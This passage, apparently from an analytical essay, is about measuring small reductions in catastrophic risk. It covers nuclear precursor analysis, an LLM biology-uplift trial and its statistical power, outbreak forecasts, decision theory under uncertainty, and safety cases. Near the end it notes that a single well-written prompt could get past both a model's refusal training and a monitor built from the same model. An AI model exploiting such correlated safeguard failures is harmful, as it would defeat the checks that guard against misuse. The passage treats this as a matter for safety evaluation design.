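The early steps in each chain have happened, and a model estimates only the later ones. This gives regulators far more evidence than a count of core damage accidents, which is nearly always zero. An engineer could recalculate the risk from every precursor, assuming more reliable generators, and compare the totals. Errors elsewhere in the model would largely cancel, as they do in Righetti's comparison.

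Even so, the data are too sparse to reveal small changes. The *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. Their overall rate showed no significant trend during the decade (p = 0.6). Hunter takes the absence of significant increases as a sign that plants' efforts to manage risk are working.

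That conclusion is stronger than the test can support. If 74 precursors are split between two five-year periods, their rate has to fall by about half for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Detecting a 10% fall would take about 1,500 precursors in the earlier period alone. Of the nine trends that Hunter tested, only a decline at one type of reactor was significant, with a p-value of 0.05. Nine independent tests would produce at least one p-value that low 37% of the time even if nothing had changed.

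The total risk is even harder to track, because two precursors account for about 65% of it and the other 72 for the rest. A measure that prevented all 72 would reduce the number of precursors by 97% but the total risk by only about 35%. Counts of AI incidents would have the same problem if a few near-disasters accounted for most of the risk.

AI developers could set up a similar programme. When one safeguard failed, they could estimate the chance that the remaining ones would have failed too. But the NRC can draw on compulsory reports and long records of how often pumps, valves and generators break. AI developers would have to base the probabilities mostly on judgement, at least at first, and their models and safeguards would keep changing.

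### From a laboratory trial to outbreak risk

Active Site's trial of 153 novices measured one step in the chain, whether people could do the laboratory work. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters how likely an outbreak would be given different results, which links the measured effect to a forecast of catastrophic risk.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a trial in which Active Site randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and LLMs. Participants worked without guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions, using harmless materials. The LLMs ran without the classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests. Staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

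| Task | Internet only | Internet and LLMs | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |
| Growing cells (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% | +13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18.4% | 15.6% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Producing a virus (core) | 11.8% | 18.2% | +6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | +3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |

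Only five people in the internet group and four in the LLM group completed all three core tasks. The other results are weak evidence that LLMs helped somewhat. Among the 128 participants who attended regularly, 79.7% of those with LLMs succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of those without (p = 0.025). But this was one of four secondary outcomes, and the researchers did not correct for testing several. Four independent tests would produce at least one false positive about 19% of the time.

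The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the LLM group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually completed the earlier ones and is counted each time. After seeing how few participants had finished, the researchers fitted a model that combined results from all the tasks. They estimated that LLMs multiplied the chance of completing the core tasks by 1.32, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

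The trial also shows why a chain model needs the probability of each step given the earlier ones. Multiplying the internet group's separate success rates for the three core tasks gives 1.2%, less than a fifth of the 6.6% who completed all three. The product is too low because people who are good at one task tend to be good at the others, and because participants could attempt the virus task only after succeeding at growing cells.

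### What the trial could detect

The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without LLMs and 40.4% with them. About 75 people per group would have given them 90% power to detect that difference. With an internet-only rate of 6.6%, the minimum detectable effect was a rise to about 20% in a one-sided test like the one they used. In a two-sided test, it was a rise to about 22%, more than three times the internet-only rate.

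A rise from 6.6% to 22% is 15 percentage points. The rougher figure of 11 points in the comparison of metrics is lower because it was calculated using the variation expected at a 6% success rate for both groups, and results vary more at 22%.

Righetti, who was also a senior author of Active Site's trial, used a 10-point increase in laboratory success as the threshold for a large rise in risk. The trial had only about a 60% chance of detecting an increase of that size. The comparison is loose, because the threshold is for making influenza from start to finish over three months, while the trial tested separate tasks over eight weeks. Still, a trial of this size could easily miss an effect that corresponds to a large rise in risk in the model.

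The result is strong evidence against a very large effect but only weak evidence against a small one. The table takes 6.6% as the true success rate without LLMs. It shows the probability of four successes out of 77 if LLMs make no difference, divided by the probability of the same result if LLMs raise the rate.

| True success rate with LLMs | Likelihood ratio in favour of no effect |
|---|---|
| 27% (the median forecast) | 230,000 |
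| 20% | 960 |
| 10% | 2.8 |
| 7.3% (a tenth higher) | 1.15 |

The trial therefore almost ruled out novices getting as much help from mid-2025 models under these conditions as forecasters expected. But it barely distinguished between no effect and a 10% increase.

### What the result implied for risk

Learning the trial's results lowered the forecasters' median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

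Parry and colleagues also asked what the risk would be if someone repeated the trial in 2026 and a given share of the LLM group succeeded.

| LLM group's success in a repeat trial | Median outbreak risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

The smallest rise that the trial could reliably detect was from 6.6% to 22%. Interpolating between these points, we estimate that this would raise the risk from about 0.33% to 0.64%, so the trial could have missed an effect that nearly doubled the risk. A rise of 6.9 percentage points, the upper end of the trial's 95% interval, would add about 0.14 percentage points to the risk, an increase of two-fifths. A null result from this trial is therefore compatible with an effect several times larger than the one-tenth change in the running example.

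The curve also implies a pathway share, the share s of the risk that depends on novices' laboratory success. If that part of the risk rises in proportion to success, a fivefold increase in success multiplies the total risk by 1 + 4s. The forecasters' estimates rise by a factor of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, so s is about a third. The tenfold increase to 50% success gives about 37%.

This share is probably too high as an estimate of the causal effect. A trial in which 25% of novices succeeded would also suggest that LLMs could help skilled attackers, and forecasters would reasonably raise their risk estimates partly for that reason. A safeguard that reduced novices' success to 5% would not necessarily remove the danger from anyone else. The levels on the curve are also hard to reconcile with the forecasters' other answers. Before the trial, the median forecaster expected 27% of the LLM group to succeed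 and put the risk at 0.3%, but the curve gives more than twice that risk for a success rate of 25%.

If we nevertheless accept a share of one third, we can estimate the effect of a safeguard that stops LLMs from giving novices any help with this work. In the model that combined all the tasks, LLMs multiply success by 1.32, so removing their help would cut it by 1 − 1/1.32, or 24%. Total risk would fall by a third of that, or 8%, which is close to the 10% in the running example. If half of the prevented risk moved to other routes, for instance because people switched to models without safeguards, total risk would fall by 4%.

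At the forecasters' later median of 0.2%, an 8% cut removes 0.016 percentage points of risk a year, or 1.6 basis points. That is large enough to matter, but the trial does not establish whether the safeguard lowers or raises risk. The interval for the effect of LLMs runs from 0.69 to 2.35. With the same share and no displacement, the safeguard could lower total risk by as much as 19% or raise it by as much as 15%, and errors in the share would widen that range.

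A larger trial could measure this step better. To cut the total risk by a tenth through a pathway with a one-third share, a safeguard would have to reduce novices' success by 30%, for example from 5% to 3.5%. Detecting that reduction with 80% power would take about 2,800 people in each group, 37 times as many as Active Site had. Even a trial that large would not measure the pathway's share or the displacement, which would still have to be estimated by judgement.

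### Whether the result still applies

The trial tested models from the summer of 2025, so its result may not hold for later models. Even then, LLMs helped much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to LLMs raised novices' accuracy on such tasks from about 5% to more than 17%. Applying that improvement directly to the laboratory step would have greatly overestimated LLMs' effect in Active Site's trial.

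Laboratory work depends on practical skills that are hard to learn from text, but a later analysis suggests that this explains only part of the gap. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues examined participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026). They found that the models had often given wrong advice, and that some failures that looked like poor laboratory technique had begun with mistakes in planning. Models from 2026 no longer made several of the same errors, so Rodriguez and colleagues think that future trials could find a larger effect.

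The forecasters expected slower change. After learning the 2025 result, their median prediction was that 7% of the LLM group would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. If 5% of the internet group succeeded each time, the 2026 trial would need about 2,200 people per group to detect the difference with 80% power, and the 2030 trial would need about 320.

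## Deciding when the effect cannot be measured

People usually have to choose between safety interventions before anyone can show that any of them lowers the risk. A government with time to pass only one bill may not be able to wait for a trial with 2,800 people in each group, and a comparison that requires 148,000 worlds is impossible.

### Choosing without significance

Health services often have to choose between treatments on weak evidence. Claxton (1999), in *The irrelevance of inference*, argued that they should adopt the treatment with the highest expected net benefit, whether or not its advantage is statistically significant. For two treatments, the relevant quantity is the incremental net benefit,

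INB = K × (difference in average effect) − (difference in average cost),

where K is what the health service will pay for one more unit of effect. *Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?* (2020) explains the reasoning. The service has to fund one treatment or the other, so keeping the old one until the new one passes a test is also a choice. Patients lose as much when the service wrongly keeps a treatment as when it wrongly adopts one, and it doesn't matter which treatment came first.

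*Decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Van Claster and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a statistician who has to catch a train. One bus has arrived in time on 70% of past trips and another on 67%, a difference with a p-value of 0.6. The statistician should still take the first bus, since the alternative is to choose by tossing a coin. In a medical example, a model would spare a net nine men in every 100 a prostate biopsy, but the p-value for this advantage is 0.058 in a study of 600 men. Doctors who waited for significance would continue the unnecessary biopsies.

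If two safety interventions cost the same and have no other effects, the rule is to choose the one with the larger expected reduction in risk, even if the difference is a hundredth of a basis point. This assumes that the decision cannot be postponed and that the expected values are sound.

### What guesses do to expected values

GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) challenges the second assumption. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, objects to ranking options by a formula full of rough guesses because the ranking ignores how reliable each estimate is. For example, ranking restaurants by average rating alone would put one with three reviews averaging 5 stars above one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75.

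Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the option with the highest estimate will, on average, turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased, because an overestimate helps an option rank first. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that this option may still be the right choice, even if its estimated value is too high.

Choosing the option with the highest estimate also works less well when some estimates are much noisier than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, titotal simulated 15 well-studied and 15 speculative charities. The two groups were equally good on average, but the errors in the speculative estimates were four times as large. A speculative charity ranked first 93% of the time, usually wrongly. A donor who ignored the speculative charities would have saved nearly twice as many lives as one who chose the charity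 with the highest estimate.

Waiting for significant results would not remove the optimism, because studies with low power also exaggerate the effects that they find significant.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards the average effect that one would have expected beforehand:

adjusted estimate = α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior average,

α = 1 / [1 + (σ_error / σ_true)²].

Here σ_error is the standard deviation of the estimate's error, and σ_true is the standard deviation of the true effects across interventions of that kind.

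Suppose a funder can afford one of two equally expensive interventions, A and B. The present risk is 1%, and the guesses are that A would cut it by a relative 10% and B by 8%, with A's guess much rougher. The funder thinks the true relative effects of interventions like these average zero, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Guessed cut in the risk | 10% | 8% |
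| Standard deviation of the error in the guess | 10 points | 2.5 points |
| Weight on the guess (α) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Adjusted cut | 2% | 6.4% |
| Standard deviation after adjustment | 4.5 points | 2.2 points |
| Chance that it raises the risk | 33% | 0.2% |

The funder should choose B, which lowers the risk by an expected 6.4 basis points, compared with 2 for A. If the funder had taken the guesses literally, it would have chosen A. A significance test would not have favoured either option, because the two-point gap between the guesses is a fifth of its standard error.

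The adjustment also relies on guesses. GiveWell can look at trials, and titotal reports that GiveWell multiplies the measured benefit of deworming by 0.13 because the evidence comes almost entirely from one experiment. But nobody knows the true effects of past interventions on catastrophic risk, so σ_true is a judgement. Its exact value does not affect the choice in this example, because B stays ahead unless true effects have a standard deviation above 19 points or such interventions cut the risk by more than 7.3% on average. If the guesses for A and B were equally rough, A would stay ahead.

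### What a study is worth

The funder could pay for a study before choosing. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* defines the value of new information as the expected net benefit of choosing with it, minus the expected net benefit of choosing now. (The measure used earlier to rank forecasting questions counted any reduction in uncertainty, even one that would not affect a choice.) If B would remain the better option after every possible result, the study is worth nothing to this funder, even if it would reveal a lot about A.

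The table shows the value of studies that estimate A's effect on the risk with different standard errors. The last column uses $100 million per basis point, the lower end of the price range that the proposal for a .01% Fund suggests.

| Standard error of the study | Cut it must find for the funder to switch to A | Chance of such a result | Value in basis points | Worth paying at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
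| 10 points | 28% | 0.8% | 0.005 | $0.5 million |
| 5 points | 12% | 7% | 0.09 | $9 million |
| 2.5 points | 7.8% | 13% | 0.25 | $25 million |
| None (a perfect study) | 6.4% | 16% | 0.38 | $38 million |

Halving the standard error from 10 points to 5 makes the study nearly 20 times as valuable, because a study with the larger error almost never justifies a switch. But reaching 5 points by counting catastrophes would take almost 80,000 worlds in each group. A real study would have to measure an intermediate metric instead, and its standard error would have to include the uncertainty in converting that metric into risk.

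Health economists use the same reasoning to decide how large a trial should be. *A new approach for sample size calculation in cost-effectiveness studies* (Bader, Cossin et al., 2018) describes a planned trial of telemedicine for nursing home residents with chronic wounds, in which each participant would cost about €2,257. The method adds participants in pairs until the next pair would cost more than it is expected to save by making a wrong choice less likely. This gives a total of 328, close to the 306 that a conventional calculation gives for 80% power. In another of the paper's examples, the two methods differ more, giving 12,951 and 17,350 per group.

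The methods differ because Bader and colleagues count how many people the decision will affect, which the power formula doesn't include. A catastrophe could affect everyone, so a much larger study can be worthwhile if its results could change what someone does.

Studies can be especially valuable when it is unclear whether an intervention raises or lowers risk. Brinkman's *Why even experts don't know what to do about AI risk* quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, who thinks the odds of doing good through AI safety work are worse than 51 to 49 and may be closer to "50+ε%". Suppose an intervention has a 51% chance of cutting a 1% risk by a tenth and a 49% chance of raising it by a tenth. The expected reduction is 0.2 basis points, compared with 10 in the running example.

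If the funder could learn the sign of the effect and decline the intervention when it was harmful, the expected reduction in risk would be 5.1 basis points. With a study that got the sign right only 60% of the time, the expected reduction would be 1.1 basis points, still more than with no study. Reaching 60% accuracy by counting catastrophes would take about 1,300 worlds in each group, which is far fewer than a conventional test would need but still infeasible.

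### The costs of the two errors

A study of a possible danger can miss it or raise a false alarm, and the costs of these errors should determine how much evidence it takes to sound the alarm. Let δ be the signal-to-noise ratio if the danger is real, and t the number of standard errors above zero at which researchers report a danger. If the danger is as likely to be real as not, the expected cost is

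½ [C_miss × Φ(t − δ) + C_false × Φ(−t)],

where C_miss and C_false are the costs of the two errors, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The cost is lowest when

t = δ/2 + ln(C_false / C_miss) / δ.

A conventional study has δ = 2.8 and t = 1.96. That threshold is best only if a false alarm is 4.8 times as bad as a miss. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is 0.58. Lowering t to 0.58 raises the chance of a false alarm from 2.5% to 28%, but it cuts the chance of a miss from 20% to 1.3% and reduces the expected loss by about four-fifths.

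Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, apply this concern to uplift studies, which measure how much AI helps people do harmful things. They define uplift, U, as people's performance with AI divided by their performance with ordinary tools. Because a missed danger is worse than a false alarm, they ask for at least 95% power at the smallest effect that would matter for safety, with a 5% false positive rate. Some of the studies they review had as few as eight people per group. They would also report results without strict corrections for multiple tests, because such corrections can hide real risks.

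Their standard is stricter than 80% power, but in a one-sided test it still treats false alarms and missed effects as equally bad, since each has a 5% chance. If missing an effect is worse, that would justify accepting more false alarms. The required study size also depends heavily on which effect matters. The table assumes that 6.6% of people succeed without AI, as in Active Site's trial.

| Smallest uplift of concern | Success rate with AI | People per group for 95% power |
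|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 44 |
| 2 | 13% | 440 |
| 1.3 | 8.6% | 3,900 |

Vaccaro and colleagues give U ≥ 5 as an example of a standard, and Active Site's trial, with about 76 people per group, was large enough to meet it. But if a third of the outbreak risk depends on novices' success, as Parry and colleagues' forecasts implied, an uplift of only 1.3 would raise the total risk by a tenth.

When a result is not significant, Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to test for equivalence instead of reporting "no significant difference". Researchers first choose the largest effect they would consider harmless. They then run two one-sided tests, one in each direction, to rule out anything larger. The result passes if its 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the positive and negative limits.

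For all three core tasks in Active Site's trial, that interval runs from roughly −8.5 to 5.5 percentage points. The trial would pass with limits of 10 points and fail with limits of 5. To choose between those limits, someone has to say how much catastrophic risk each would allow.

### Testing many interventions together

Several small effects can add up to one that is easier to detect. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* describes 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks. Only five found a significant benefit on their own, but all 24 together showed a clear 22% reduction in deaths.

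Suppose a country adopts 20 safety measures, each of which removes a tenth of the remaining risk. The risk falls from 1% to about 0.12% (1% × 0.9^20). Detecting this drop by counting catastrophes would still take about 1,130 worlds in each group, according to the sample-size formula. We have one world, and a decade without a catastrophe in it would raise a 50% belief that the whole programme worked to 50.2%.

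The fall could also be much smaller. If each of the 20 measures cut the risk by 2%, the adjusted guess for A, the total would fall to 0.67%, and detecting the change would take about 11,700 worlds per group. If all 20 acted on one pathway that made up a fifth of the risk, the total could not fall below 0.8%.

Pooling is much more useful for intermediate metrics, because researchers can run thousands of tests. If a model's harm rate starts at 1% and each of 20 safeguards cuts it by a tenth, testing one safeguard alone takes 148,000 prompts with it and 148,000 without it. Testing all 20 together takes about 1,130 prompts with them and 1,130 without them.

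A successful test of the bundle doesn't show which safeguards worked. If 15 of them each cut the harm rate by a tenth and five each raised it by a tenth, the bundle would still lower it from 1% to 0.33%, and nobody would know that dropping those five would lower it to 0.21%. Researchers can find out by switching each safeguard on or off at random for every prompt, so that each answer gives evidence about all 20. If the safeguards work independently, this takes about 800,000 prompts, compared with 5.9 million for 20 separate tests.

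Neither design validates the metric, so all 20 estimates share any weakness in its link to catastrophic risk.

### Requiring safe designs

When a risk is too small to measure, some industries regulate it by requiring particular designs. Airliner rules require that no single system failure can cause a catastrophe and that the structure can withstand 1.5 times the heaviest load expected in service. Engineers can check that an aircraft meets these requirements before it carries passengers.

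When a failure rate is too low to test directly, engineers can add a backup system and test each system separately. By the rule of three, it takes three million trials without a failure to show that a system fails less than once in a million uses. Two independent barriers that each fail once in 1,000 uses will fail together once in a million uses, and engineers can check each with about 3,000 trials. But if one in 100 of the first barrier's failures has a cause that also disables the second, the two will fail together about 11 times in a million uses.

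An argument therefore has to connect the parts to the whole. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes an assurance case as a hierarchy of claims in which evidence supports the lowest claims and the top claim is that the system is acceptable. An assurance case about safety is called a safety case. The US agencies that regulate medicines and road vehicles promote assurance cases, and Britain requires safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations.

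Commercial aviation provides the best evidence that this kind of regulation can work. Fatal accidents per flight have fallen by more than 90% since the 1960s, and there are enough flights to be sure of it. Training, navigation and accident investigation also improved, so the record is stronger evidence for the measures as a whole than for any one design rule.

There is less evidence for safety cases in particular. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) and *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) concern users' views, which cannot show whether accidents became rarer. In a 2020 paper cited in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), M. S. Graydon was still working towards hypotheses about how well safety cases work.

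A bad safety case can also give false reassurance. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review in 2009 found serious faults in the Nimrod's safety case, which had suffered from a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades.

AI regulators could likewise require several barriers against misuse, such as refusal training, a separate monitor and identity checks, and test each one without estimating Δ. They could not multiply the failure rates to get the combined rate, because one well-written prompt might get past both the model and a monitor built from the same model. Testers would have to attack the barriers together to measure how often they fail at the same time.
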